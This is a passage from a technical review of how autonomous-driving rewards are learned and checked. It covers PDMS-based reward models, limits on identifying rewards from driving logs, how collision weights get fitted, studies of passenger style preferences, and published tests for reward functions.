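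The same experiment also shows a fault in the rules. Bench2Drive's comfort score fell from 42.9 to 19.2 with the student's reward and to 14.8 with the exact PDMS. PDMS scores comfort as pass or fail, and nearly every path in the training data passes, so it does little to reward smoother driving. The exact PDMS led to a higher driving score than the student's reward but a lower comfort score, so a student that matched PDMS more closely would probably not have prevented the drop.

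Errors average out less well when the student has to choose a path in a single scene. Chen and colleagues had a policy called AdaThinkDrive generate four plans per scene. Always picking the plan with the highest true PDMS would have raised the average PDMS from 90.3 to 93.0. The student's picks raised it to 90.5, less than a tenth of the possible gain. Its picks scored slightly lower than the policy's ordinary plans on collisions (98.0 against 98.4), road edges and time-to-collision, but a higher progress score (87.1 against 84.4) offset these losses.

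### IRL-VLA and DrivoR

*IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) also traded safety for progress. Its reward model learns to predict eight of the nine EPDMS subscores from several cameras, with NAVSIM's simulator providing the target scores. Jiang and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning, although the model doesn't infer a reward from drivers' choices. To vary the training data, they used a planner's unfinished paths, typical human paths from other scenes, and scenes with a shifted starting position.

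Training a policy with this reward raised its EPDMS on difficult NAVSIM scenes from 74.4 to 74.9. Progress rose from 83.9 to 96.2, while the collision score fell from 98.3 to 96.9 and the road-edge score from 92.4 to 91.3. This may be because the paper defines the reward as a weighted sum of all the subscores. If the training code did the same, extra progress could offset the penalty for a collision. The half-point gain also depended on how strongly the policy was kept imitating human driving. It came from the best of three settings, and the other two lowered EPDMS to 73.9 and 73.4.

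*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) introduces DrivoR, a planner of about 40 million parameters that generates candidate trajectories from four cameras. A separate part of the network predicts each candidate's subscores, and the car follows the candidate with the highest combined score. Because the subscores stay separate, engineers can change how much each one counts without retraining, for example to favour comfort over speed. The loss treats each subscore as a probability, so a path with a 10% risk of leaving the road can lose a tenth of its score instead of all or none of it.

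DrivoR's PDMS is 93.1 with the standard training data and 94.6 with 134,000 extra simulated samples. The human drivers score 94.8, but they drive differently. They lose nearly all of the other 5.2 points on progress, because they cover only 87.5% of PDM-Closed's distance. Their collision and road-edge scores are perfect because *NAVSIM* removed every scene in which the human path scored below 0.8. DrivoR covers 91.6% of the distance, but its path leaves the drivable area in 0.8% of scenes, or about 100 of the 12,000 in the test.

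Ranking good paths against each other is harder than rejecting bad ones. In tests for *Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk* (2026), a baseline scorer sometimes chose a low-scoring path from a group of near-identical good ones. Path shape alone predicted the order of good candidates with a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect. Adding the predicted risk along each path raised the correlation to 0.53.

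A scorer with too little information can also favor staying parked, which earns 0.58. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that two variants of DrivoR, one without a camera and one that relied on memory, often failed to set off on Bench2Drive. Selecting trajectories by predicted progress alone raised the first variant's driving score from 0.5 to 11.6 and the second's from 26.6 to 34.7, but it didn't help the version with cameras.

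### Learning the order of risks

The scores that the rules assign are partly arbitrary, and a network trained to copy them reproduces the arbitrary part too. A safety engineer may be certain that a spot the car and a cyclist would reach at the same time is more dangerous than one the cyclist will cross later, but not know whether it is twice or ten times as dangerous.

DRiF, introduced in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses only the order in which rules rank points by risk. It samples 300 points on the ground around the car in each frame, and the rules sort the risky ones into three classes. The most dangerous class contains points where the car and another road user would be at the same time. The second contains points where their paths cross at different times, and the third contains points that only the other road user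 would occupy. Within a class, the rules compare detailed scores and ignore near-ties.

A network then learns a risk value r for every point. For a pair in which point i is riskier than point j, the loss is

max(0, γ − (r_i − r_j))

where γ is the gap that training aims for. Suppose γ is 1 and the network gives 2.0 to the meeting point and 1.4 to the later crossing. The loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and it reaches 0 once the gap is 1.

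On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, a planner trained with these comparisons had a driving score of 88.8 and completed 75.9% of routes successfully. The same planner trained to predict the rules' absolute risk values scored 85.4 and completed 70.5%. The difference in success is 12 routes, and Tian and colleagues report only one result for each version, so this only suggests that comparisons work better. Training on absolute values brought almost no improvement over TransFuser++, an existing planner without risk labels, which scored 85.7 and completed 69.1%.

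DRiF's risk values help train the planner's internal representation of the scene, but nobody has yet used them as a reward for reinforcement learning. Like DriveIRL's scores, they lack a common scale across scenes. The order of the three classes is also hand-specified, and all the tests took place in the CARLA simulator.

### How much of the score comes from people

Raising a policy's PDMS by training it with a copy of PDMS shows that the copy is good enough for training but, as with DriveDPO, not that people would prefer the new driving. Even a perfect copy of EPDMS would have disagreed with DriveCritic's human rater on most of the pairs that Song and colleagues selected as difficult for the rules.

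Some parts of these rewards do depend on human driving, as the table shows.

| Part of the reward | Source |
|---|---|
| Rules for collisions, road edges, time to collision and comfort | Rule writers at NAVSIM, following nuPlan |
| Weights of 5, 5 and 2 | The PDM-Closed planner and the 2023 nuPlan competition |
| Standard for full progress | PDM-Closed's own driving |
| Waived penalties in EPDMS | The recorded human driver |
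| Command following in DriveReward | The human's endpoint, with a threshold that Chen and colleagues set |
| Legality in DriveReward | Qwen3.5's answers to a prompt by Chen and colleagues |
| Classes of risk in DRiF | Rules that Tian and colleagues adapted from earlier risk formulas |

The human driver's recorded drive can be used to excuse a fault or mark the right exit, but no part of the table records anyone's opinion of a path. The weights would be the easiest part to change to reflect human preferences. A model can learn from rule-based labels to predict from camera images whether a wheel left the road, but how much progress to trade for a smooth ride is a matter of preference, which PDMS sets with three weights. An engineer could keep predicted subscores like DrivoR's and fit those weights to human comparisons, which should take far fewer ratings than training a whole reward model,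 though none of these projects tried it.

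## What recorded driving cannot tell about the reward

Inferring a whole reward function from driving leaves far more freedom than fitting only the three PDMS weights, so very different reward functions can fit the same log equally well. More data of the same kind does not help to choose between them.

A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if no other reward function could have produced those data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data. They treat a data source as a function f that turns the true reward R into data f(R), so no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂ if f(R₁) = f(R₂). If both rewards lead to the same policy on the roads in the log, an engineer who only wants the best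 policy for those roads can use either. But the chosen reward may be badly misleading if the engineer wants to interpret its weights or use it on other roads.

### Two rewards for passing a cyclist

Suppose a car can be in three states: behind a cyclist, beside the cyclist, or past the cyclist. The example ends when the car is past the cyclist. The table gives two reward functions for the possible moves.

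| Move | Reward A | Added term | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out (behind to beside) | −4 | +9 | 5 |
| Finish passing (beside to past) | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| Wait until the cyclist turns off (behind to past) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Drop back (beside to behind) | −2 | −9 | −11 |

The added term comes from a *potential* Φ, a number attached to each state. Here Φ is 9 beside the cyclist and 0 in the other two states. The new reward for a move from state s to state s′ is

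R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in this example.

Starting behind the cyclist, overtaking returns −4 + 10 = 6 under reward A and 5 + 1 = 6 under reward B. Waiting returns 3 under both. Starting beside the cyclist, finishing the pass returns 6 more than dropping back and trying again under both rewards (10 against 4 under A, 1 against −5 under B). The best policy and the differences in return are therefore the same, so a driver who sometimes makes the worse choice would do so equally often under either reward.

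Skalse and colleagues credit the general result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Each state's potential is added when the car arrives and subtracted when it departs, so over a whole drive only the potentials of the first and last states remain. A car can't collect points by repeatedly pulling out and dropping back, because it loses 6 points on each loop under both rewards. Points for keeping to the lane centre don't cancel in this way, so a car could collect them repeatedly.

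However, under reward A the driver dislikes pulling alongside a cyclist and does it to get past, while under reward B she seems to enjoy it. We can't tell which is right from any log of her driving on this road.

In a state with three possible actions, even unlimited data give only two independent probabilities, because the three must add up to 1, but there are three rewards to find. The data therefore leave one number per state undetermined, and choosing it amounts to choosing a potential. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the driver takes it. If she overtakes 90% of the time and waits otherwise, the reward is log 0.9 = −0.11 for overtaking and log 0.1 = −2.30 for waiting. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly but contains nothing that an imitation policy would not.

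Recorded driving is consistent with more than one reward, so economists often assume the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, such as 0 for holding speed. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward based on a wrong anchor still fits the data perfectly but gives wrong predictions when conditions change. Restricting the reward to a few weighted features, as Huang and colleagues did, can also leave a single answer. That answer is single because of the restriction, so it is only as good as the choice of features.

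### What unlimited data would settle

Skalse and colleagues proved what several kinds of data determine about the reward in a fixed environment. The noisy drivers and raters in the table follow the exponential formula of maximum-entropy IRL, with a known level of noise.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Actions of drivers who always choose the best option, in every state | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |
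| Drives by noisy drivers | Potentials, how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, and moves that drivers can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete drives | Potentials that are equal in all starting states, and unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Only physically impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | At least the scale of the reward, and sometimes all differences in size |

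Noisy raters reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of their mistakes shows how close two options are. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely with people. Real datasets are also finite.

In the second row, recorded driving doesn't determine how an action's reward divides among its outcomes. If one pass in a hundred ends in an emergency stop, a reward of −100 for each stop has the same average as a reward of −1 for every pass, so the two rewards produce the same driving. On a windy bridge where five passes in a hundred end in an emergency stop, the first reward averages −5 per pass, while the second still averages −1.

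### Why the same ambiguity matters on another road

Many reward models compute a score from only the situation and the action, not from what the action leads to. Suppose an engineer stores rewards A and B in that form and uses them on a narrower street, where half the attempts to pull out fail and leave the car behind the cyclist.

Under reward A, trying once and then waiting if the attempt fails returns −4 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. Waiting from the start returns 3, so the car waits. Under reward B, every attempt earns 5. If x is the return from trying until an attempt succeeds, then x = 5 + ½ × 1 + ½x, so x = 11, and the car keeps swinging out towards oncoming traffic. On the wide street, the loss of 9 points on finishing the pass cancelled the extra 9 for attempting it, but on the narrow street the car also earns the extra 9 on failed attempts, without getting beside the cyclist.

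Storing the outcome as well would avoid this only if the reward for a failed attempt were correct, and that reward can't be learned from the wide street, where no attempt failed. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a method can't determine how rewards divide among outcomes, the learned reward could imply almost anything wherever the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes. A reward can therefore carry over to a wet road, as Russell hopes, only with extra assumptions about its form or extra data.

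A log of the same drivers on both streets would distinguish the two rewards, because on the narrow street drivers with reward A would wait and drivers with reward B would keep trying. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that behaviour in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Dry and icy roads might qualify, but only if the drivers' preferences stay the same and the drivers know how ice changes their braking.

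### Why the logs do not set the collision weight

The penalty for a collision is the number that matters most, and ordinary driving leaves it open. Let c(τ) be 1 if a trajectory ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, and let w be its weight in a linear reward. Since the human didn't crash, the maximum-entropy gradient for w, the human's value minus the model's average, is

c(τ_human) − Σ P(τ) c(τ) = −P(crash)

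where P(crash) is the total probability that the model gives to candidates that crash.

If no candidate crashes, P(crash) is 0 and the crash weight w stays at the starting value the engineer chose. If the fit also penalises large weights, w shrinks to 0 and the reward has no crash penalty.

If some candidates crash, the gradient is always negative. The exponential formula gives every candidate a nonzero probability, so lowering w always improves the fit slightly. The weight falls until a penalty on large weights balances the gradient or the engineer stops the fitting. The table shows the result for scenes with two candidates that are identical except that one crashes. The weight starts at 0 and each update has a step size of 1.

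| What stops the fit | Learned collision weight |
|---|---|
| 100 updates on one scene | −4.6 |
| 1,000 updates on one scene | −6.9 |
| 10,000 updates on one scene | −9.2 |
| Penalty of 0.01w², one scene | −2.8 |
| Penalty of 0.01w², ten scenes | −4.7 |
| Penalty of 0.01w², 100 scenes | −6.6 |

The driver behaves the same way in every row, but with a fixed penalty, she appears to dislike crashing more when the log is longer. The data determine the sign of w, but the fitting procedure determines its size.

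A rough estimate of the collision weight w may be enough for ranking candidates, because w only has to outweigh the other features. Training a policy requires a more precise estimate, because w determines how much collision risk the policy accepts. Suppose passing a cyclist now saves time worth 0.05 points. With w = −2.8, the pass has a positive expected return at any collision risk below 0.05 / 2.8, or about 1.8%. With w = −9.2, the limit is about 0.5%, which is still too high for a public road.

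Adding real crashes to the log would stop w from falling without limit. If one scene in 10,000 ended in a collision, w would settle at log(1/9,999) = −9.2, the weight at which a driver would *choose* to crash that often. But almost nobody chooses to crash, so the fitted weight would measure how often people make mistakes rather than how strongly they prefer to avoid crashing.

### Wants, beliefs and abilities

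Even without a crash, a driver's action depends on what she believed and could do, as well as what she wanted. If a driver passes a cyclist much too closely, saving time worth 2 points but running a 1% risk of contact, several explanations fit the log.

| Explanation | Her cost of contact | Risk she perceived | Cost she expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is careless | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| She misjudged the gap | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
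| She didn't see the cyclist | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

In each case the expected penalty is below 2, so she passes. A method that assumes she perceived the true risk of 0.01 would estimate her penalty for contact at less than 2 / 0.01 = 200 points. For the driver who misjudged the gap, this estimate is at least 50 times too low.

In economics, rational expectations is the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that could drop this assumption. Players presumably want to win the game, so the study could treat the reward as known and infer the servers' beliefs about where to aim. In driving, however, the reward is unknown and there is no record of drivers' beliefs.

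Research on perception can narrow the possibilities. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) assume that drivers judge distance and speed from the visual angle of the vehicle ahead and how fast that angle grows. At the same closing speed, the angle grows about 16 times as fast at 25 metres as at 100 metres. People can't detect the growth below some rate. A driver who doesn't slow down at 100 metres may therefore want a large gap but not yet perceive that it is closing. In one of their simulations, the modelled driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car ahead had started braking.

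Drivers' physical limits matter as well. Schumann and colleagues model a 0.2-second pause for moving the foot between pedals, and limits on how abruptly the driver can press them and how many plans she can consider. An automated car doesn't need that pause. If its reward is learned from late, hard human braking without allowing for these limits, the reward may favor braking late, much as a policy that imitates late takeovers learns to act late.

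### Speeding and other common violations

Traffic violations raise the same difficulty, although many are deliberate. Suppose that on a street with a limit of 50 km/h, 60% of drivers choose 55 km/h and 40% choose 50. If these are the only two options, the fitted reward for 55 km/h is higher by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward will always drive at 55 km/h, so every car in the fleet will speed, although only 60% of the recorded drivers did.

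Driving logs don't show why people speed. They may be in a hurry, keeping up with traffic, unaware of the limit, or confident that nobody will fine them. Only being in a hurry clearly reflects what they want from a drive. A driver who expects a $100 fine once in a thousand trips expects speeding to cost 10 cents per trip. A manufacturer whose cars record every violation faces a different risk of penalties, so the drivers' trade-off is a poor guide to its own.

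Deleting every violation from the log, or forbidding all of them, would also give poor results. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) describes a car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. A car that never crosses the line stays there while a queue forms behind it. For his doctorate at Delft University of Technology, Lucas Suryana developed a software layer that weighs people's reasons and expectations as well as the rules.

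EPDMS waives rules that the human driver also broke, which helps with the solid line, but a similar waiver for speed limits would excuse most of the drivers in the example above. An engineer who wants to allow one violation and forbid the other has to judge when breaking the rule is justified, which can't be inferred from how often drivers break it in the log.

### Whose driving counts

A reward fitted to pooled logs gives the most weight to the drivers who contribute the most scenes. Someone who drives 30,000 kilometres a year counts as much as three people who drive 10,000 each. Children, people who can't drive and many older people contribute no scenes, though they cross the road in front of the car and some will ride in it. Their interests affect the learned reward only as far as drivers take account of them.

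Where the driving was recorded also matters. DriveIRL was trained only on data from Las Vegas, and the highD dataset was recorded on motorways around Cologne. Schumann and colleagues note that drivers' expectations of one another depend on culture. A gap that drivers in one city treat as an invitation to merge may be an ordinary following distance in another. Separate weights for each region would reflect such differences, but they would also build bad local habits into the reward.

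Even a reward that perfectly captured one person's driving might not suit that person as a passenger. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested this with 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). Each student drove a simulated course of 9.6 miles and later returned to ride through parts of it as a passenger. The car drove in four styles: the participant's own, a more aggressive one, a more defensive one and another participant's. None of the participants knew that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers smoothed the steering and changed the scenery to make that style harder to recognise.

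Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one of four tasks. Overall, the preferred styles were more defensive than the participants' own, with larger gaps and slower turns. This difference was clear on two tasks, but on another the average choice was slightly more aggressive than the participants' own driving. On each task, 80–93% of participants preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46–67% failed to identify their own style.

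The study was small, the simulator didn't move, and participants could only choose among four styles. The statistical test also appears to count several ratings from each person as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Later work mostly points in the same direction:

- Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports a survey of 352 people by Florida Atlantic University, in which most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving.
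- In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how cars position themselves in the lane, most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic. Only some preferred a style like their own.
- *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* found that drivers preferred an automated system whose lane changes were quite unlike theirs, though they may have liked it because it needed no intervention.

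Some studies suggest that a person's own driving is a useful guide to how they want an automated car to drive. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, summarise earlier studies as showing that imitating the driver's own style improves comfort and other aspects of the experience. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, twenty drivers chose an average of 99 km/h when driving manually and 96 km/h with partial automation, a difference that chance could explain. Drivers who chose higher speeds in one mode also tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.89).

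These results are compatible if people differ in consistent ways but want somewhat more room, or gentler turns, when someone else is driving. Researchers could then use logs to estimate how people differ, and passengers' ratings to estimate how far to shift the reward for everyone. The size of that shift is unknown, and preferences may change once people get used to automated cars. Driving style also affects people other than passengers, since a very defensive car can delay the traffic behind it.

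### A careful driver as the standard

An alternative is to ask what a good driver would do instead of what recorded drivers did. Waymo (2026) benchmarks its cars' ability to avoid crashes against ReD (Reference Driver), a model that represents a "careful and competent" human. Waymo developed ReD with Delft University of Technology, and Schumann and colleagues describe the underlying research.

The modelled driver continually predicts what other vehicles might do. She expects them to obey the rules until one breaks them, for example by drifting into her lane. If her current plan looks increasingly likely to end badly, a running total of "surprise" grows. When the total reaches a threshold, she considers new plans and chooses to brake, swerve or do both.

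Schumann and colleagues wrote the driver's preferences into the model rather than inferring them from logs. These preferences are to keep a desired speed, stay in the lane, avoid harsh control movements, avoid collisions or make them less severe, and keep enough distance to have a way out. Another term favours plans that would reduce the driver's uncertainty, though it matters little in an emergency. They tuned the parameters by hand to match human responses to a braking car ahead and an oncoming car entering the lane, then tested the same values on a third situation, where a car fails to give way at a junction.

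Collision avoidance is so rare in ordinary driving data that models trained on large logs alone have trouble reproducing it. A model that keeps perception, beliefs and preferences separate can represent a driver who wants to avoid a crash but notices the danger late.

Waymo's earlier reference model, NIEON, represents a non-impaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo (2022) reported that NIEON avoided 62.5% of a set of reconstructed crashes, while Waymo's own driving system avoided 75%. These figures equal 5/8 and 6/8, so the set may have been small. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) applies the same benchmark to reconstructed fatal collisions.

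Unlike a pooled log, a reference driver excludes drunk, distracted and reckless driving from the standard. But somebody has to decide what counts as careful and competent driving, and Waymo helped write the standard that its own cars are tested against. It has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outsiders can examine it. The model is also narrower than a reward for driving. The published version implements only the traffic norms needed in each test and assumes that the other vehicle doesn't react. It doesn't cover how long to wait behind a cyclist or how gently to pull away from a stop.

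### Remedies and their costs

A fixed safety constraint, such as DriveIRL's filter, removes the collision weight from the ranking. Every manoeuvre has some risk, so an engineer has to set a limit, such as a predicted collision risk of one in a million. This limit is also picked by hand, but a regulator can debate it more easily than a weight of −9.2. If the limit is too strict, the car will never pass a cyclist. A constraint also needs care in training, because ending an episode at each violation can make crashing earn more total reward than continuing to drive, as it did in adversarial IRL.

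Data from varied settings reduce the ambiguity directly. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two kinds of data helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. Most kinds of data from a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways, so they recommend using several. For driving, this means having logs of the same drivers on wet and dry roads, or in light and heavy traffic, and knowing how each condition changes what the car can do. Such logs are expensive to collect, reveal more about where each person goes, and would still contain few crashes.

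Asking people to choose between gambles could supply some of the information that recorded driving lacks. A rater might choose between a guaranteed one-minute delay and a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a cyclist. Skalse and colleagues show that consistent choices between gambles over whole drives determine the reward up to its scale and a potential, which would fix the penalty for a crash relative to the penalty for delay. But few people have a feel for such a small risk, so their answers may depend heavily on the wording.

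With a model of human error, the method can attribute some bad driving to perception or reaction time instead of preference. If the model specifies that a driver couldn't have detected the closing gap at 100 metres, the method won't infer that she didn't care about it. But the error model also gives the method more freedom in explaining behaviour, because almost any driving looks well-intentioned if the assumed eyesight is poor enough. Researchers therefore have to estimate the size of the errors from separate evidence, such as simulator experiments in which they know what each participant could see. Schumann and colleagues needed several such studies for three situations.

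Bayesian IRL keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts with a prior distribution p(R), which expresses what engineers consider plausible, and updates it with the demonstrations D:

p(R | D) ∝ p(D | R) p(R)

Suppose an engineer considers collision weights of 0, −5, −50 and −500 equally likely, and the log contains ten of the two-candidate scenes described above. The probability of ten safe choices is 0.1% if w = 0, about 94% if w = −5, and practically 100% for the other two. After the update, the four weights have probabilities of about 0.03%, 32%, 34% and 34%. The data nearly rule out indifference to crashing. More such scenes could eventually rule out −5 too, but no realistic number will separate −50 from −500.

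A distribution over w represents the uncertainty better than a single number, but a policy still has to act on it. A policy that maximises the average return behaves as if w were the average of the distribution, about −189. If the engineer had included −5,000 in the prior, the average would be about −1,400, so the policy now depends on the engineer's guess about extreme values instead of a hand-set penalty. A policy that prepares for the worst plausible reward would be safer but could become too cautious to merge.

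Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the applications of IRL to real driving, including those of Rosbach, Huang and Phan-Minh and their colleagues, generally learn only a single reward. One reason is computing cost. The first Bayesian method, from 2007, draws many possible rewards at random and has to solve a reinforcement-learning problem repeatedly along the way. Bajgar and colleagues instead learn a distribution over the values Q(s, a) under the best policy, from which the reward follows in one step:

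R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. This allowed them to train on raw images from two Atari games and on a simple motorway simulator. They have not applied the method to recorded human driving.

Bajgar and colleagues' method fits the distribution only where it has data, so its uncertainty estimates are least reliable in the situations that human drivers avoid. They therefore recommend adding other drives, such as those by the policy being trained. The method can also select the starting situation in which another demonstration would reduce the uncertainty most. An expert could then demonstrate how to pass a cyclist on a wet road, but after a demonstration of a safe pass, the prior would still determine the choice between −50 and −500.

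## Checking a learned reward before training with it

A learned reward can predict recorded driving well, and a policy trained with it can still drive badly. In the cyclist example, reward B fitted the driving on the wide street but sent the car towards oncoming traffic on the narrow one.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use a three-option example like this one to criticise the usual test of a reward, which is to train a policy and watch what it does. A bad reward can pass this test, and a good one can fail it if the training algorithm works poorly. The test also takes a lot of computation. Most of the checks below need no trained policy, so an engineer can run them first.

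### Eight checks for any reward function

Knox and colleagues set out eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What the engineer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Separate points for outcomes, such as arriving, from points for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the lane centre. Remove the latter or use a form that provably keeps the best policy the same |
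| 2. Preference order | Pick two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and compare their returns |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return |
| 4. Loopholes | Take a drive that shows a bad habit, edit out only the habit, and see which version has the higher return |
| 5. Missing attributes | List the outcomes that matter and look for any that leave the reward unchanged |
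| 6. Redundant attributes | Look for an outcome that two terms both count, such as damage in a collision penalty and again in repair costs |
| 7. Trial and error | Ask whether anyone adjusted the reward until a policy drove well |
| 8. Incomplete description | Write down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a drive |

Knox and colleagues think all of these checks except the seventh apply to learned rewards, because the checks don't depend on where the reward came from. Some take more work when the reward is a neural network. With a weighted sum, an engineer can look for shaping and for missing or redundant attributes by reading the list of features, but with a network she has to change the inputs and see how the output changes.

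Learning can also introduce unintended shaping. Most drivers stay near the lane centre, so inverse reinforcement learning will probably reward lane-keeping if lane-keeping is one of the features, even though drivers do it only to drive safely.

The eighth check matters because the same reward can favour different driving when the discount factor, the time between decisions or the events that end a drive change. Two of the papers that Knox and colleagues examined used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, but one made a decision every 0.4 seconds and the other every 2 seconds. A crash 20 seconds ahead keeps about 60% of its weight in the first case and 90% in the second. In adversarial IRL, the way drives ended meant that crashing early earned more reward than surviving.

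### What the checks found in published rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen clearly used shaping rewards, such as rewards for not changing lanes or for always steering straight, and two more arguably did. For ten of the papers, they reconstructed the reward in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. All ten lacked at least one attribute that Knox and colleagues consider necessary.

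Nine of the ten reward functions could be tested on how they rank two scenarios. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine ranked the crash above staying parked.

According to Knox and colleagues, the reward in the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator gives the car 1 point per metre of progress and deducts up to 0.00002 points in proportion to collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that is wrecked halfway earns about 500 points, while one that stays parked earns 0.

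These findings are now old, because Knox and colleagues posted the first version of their article in April 2021 and included only papers that were out when their survey began. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues partly updates them, although it covers some of the same papers. Most of the rewards they reviewed were plain sums that gave safety no priority over progress, and nine papers left out comfort. In the simplest designs, a low-speed bump received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists distance from the lane centre among the most common reward terms in CARLA research, so shaping is probably still widespread.

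Recent rewards can fail the preference test in other ways. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a 3.2-second stretch of driving −5 points for any collision, and the same −5 for straying more than half a metre outside the drivable area. It therefore penalises hitting a pedestrian no more heavily than driving onto an empty verge.

Abouelazm and colleagues argue that an engineer can't check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in every situation a car might meet. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of this check. The engineer describes the car and its reward in a formal model, and a program searches for a drive that breaks a stated requirement, such as the rule that no other reward may make up for an unsafe event. Any such drive reveals a fault before training starts. The method suits a reward with a few explicit terms much better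 than it suits a neural network that scores camera images.

### How many kilometres per crash a reward accepts

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre, a trip is 10 kilometres long, and a crash at the halfway mark costs 100 points. A successful trip returns 10, a crash returns 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked returns 0. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

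10p − 95(1 − p) = 0

so p = 95/105, or about 90.5%. That is 9.5 successful trips for each crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

kilometres per crash = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length = (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 100

In this scheme, the break-even distance in kilometres always equals the crash penalty in points, because every kilometre earns 1 point, including those before the crash. If human drivers had one collision per 500,000 kilometres, the penalty would need to be 500,000 points, 5,000 times as large, to give any less safe driving a negative total.

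None of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues tested required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. They estimated that teenager's crash rate by multiplying the sober rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, or 74,000 times as often as a sober one. This standard is unfair to one of the nine, which came from a racing game. It is also unfair to the reward in Sisask et al. (2026). *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* draws each simulated driver's collision coefficient at random between 0 and 1 to create varied traffic.

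Two papers from 2025 still use lenient penalties. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and −50 for a collision. The table applies the same calculation to these numbers and to PDMS, on which a parked car usually scores 7/12.

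| Reward | Success | Crash | Parked | Driving beats parking if fewer than this share of attempts end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics-Aware*, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0 | 71% |
| *Ethics-Aware*, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 0 | 63% |
| *Risk-Aware* | 100 | −50 | 0 | 67% |
| PDMS, one four-second scene | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 42% |

The reward functions in both papers also give rewards along the way, for example for speed or smoothness, so their true limits will differ. PDMS has no such terms. If a faultless path covers 40 metres, a policy that crashes every 76 metres scores as highly on PDMS as one that stands still. That may do little harm in a benchmark whose entrants all drive fairly well, but several projects have used PDMS as a training reward.

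A realistic collision penalty may stop a policy from learning to drive, because a policy that still crashes often scores best by staying parked. *DriveMind* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else produced policies that barely moved. To avoid this problem, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

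Ordinary logs don't determine the collision weight, so for many learned rewards this check measures a number set by the engineer or the fitting procedure. The check also needs returns that can be added up over a trip. Scores like DriveIRL's can't be, so they can't be converted to kilometres per crash.

### Measuring how far a reward agrees with people

A reward that fails one preference test may still be better than another that fails ten. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the degree of agreement with what they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People rank a set of drives, the reward function ranks the same set, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair. When there are no ties, it is

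(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

and so runs from −1 to 1.

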